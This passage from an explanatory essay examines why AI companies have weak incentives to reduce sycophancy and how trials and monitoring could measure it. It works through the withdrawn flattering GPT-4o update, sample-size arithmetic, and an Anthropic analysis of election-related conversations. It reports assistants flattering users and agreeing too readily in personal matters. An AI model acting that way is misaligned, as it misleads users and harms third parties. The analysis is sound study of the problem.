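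Legal liability has a similar gap. Families have sued chatbot companies over suicides, which gives the companies a strong reason to handle crises better. But the person harmed when a user doesn't apologize is usually not a customer. A sister-in-law who never hears from the user has no contract with the company, probably doesn't know that an assistant was involved, and could not prove that it made the difference. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and markets usually do little to reduce it unless regulation or public pressure makes it expensive for the company.

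The GPT-4o episode fits this account. OpenAI released the update because users liked it in an A/B test, even though its own testers were uneasy. It withdrew the update within days, once the flattery was obvious enough to embarrass the company. If the flattery had been subtler, the test results would have looked just as good, and OpenAI might have had no reason to withdraw the update.

Companies therefore have good reason to avoid gushing praise, factual errors and public scandals. They have much less reason to reduce moderate agreement in personal conversations, because users like it and part of the harm falls on other people. Some may reduce it anyway. Anthropic says it wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a trusted friend, and staff who believe in that aim can influence the product. But if a company loses users by making its assistant less agreeable, rivals could attract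 them with more agreeable ones.

### Trials before release and monitoring after it

A company can't choose well if it doesn't measure the right outcomes. An ordinary A/B test records clicks, return visits and which reply users prefer. It could also ask some of the users who agreed to take part, a few weeks later, whether they had settled a quarrel or how satisfied they were with their friends. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two versions, at the usual 5% significance threshold, a trial needs about

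15.7 ÷ *d*² people per version

| Difference to detect | People needed per version |
|---|---|
| 0.20 SD | about 390 |
| 0.05 SD | about 6,300 |
| 0.01 SD | about 157,000 |

Academic researchers struggle to recruit even the second number of participants. For a company with 1.2 billion weekly users, the third is about one user in 7,600 for each version. If only one person in ten answered the follow-up survey, the company would have to invite ten times as many, and those who answered might differ from those who did not. Waiting a month for results would also delay the release, and rivals might release their models first. The company could shorten the delay by gradually releasing the model to everyone else during the trial.

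Such a trial would have shown whether the older GPT-4o left people on better terms with others than the flattering update did. To find out how either version compares with having no assistant, the company would also need a group that went without one.

Testers should also look for problems that no one has thought to measure. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something wrong with GPT-4o that none of the company's metrics captured. The company has since said it will give such judgements more weight, even when the metrics look good. Doing so depends on managers being willing to delay a popular update because a few colleagues feel uneasy about it.

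After release, companies can monitor conversations for changes in how people use an assistant. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 Claude conversations from one week. About 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. People asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%. They more often asked questions that could help them decide for themselves, such as where a candidate stood on an issue.

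This is useful evidence against the fear that people are letting an assistant decide how they vote. However, even if all 250,000 conversations were American, 0.01% would be only 25, so a small change in the classifier could change the rate a lot. People who ask for a neutral summary of the candidates may also rely on it completely, and the 0.01% would not include them.

Monitoring detects sudden changes fastest. OpenAI, for example, took two days to recognise the problem with GPT-4o. Slow changes are harder to detect because users, topics and models all change at the same time. Monitoring also covers only one side of a relationship, so a company's records may show that a user asked for help with a message to a relative, but they usually omit the relative's reaction unless the user later describes it. Researchers could fill part of that gap by recruiting pairs of friends, couples or colleagues,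 randomly assigning one member of each pair to a different version of the assistant, and surveying the other.
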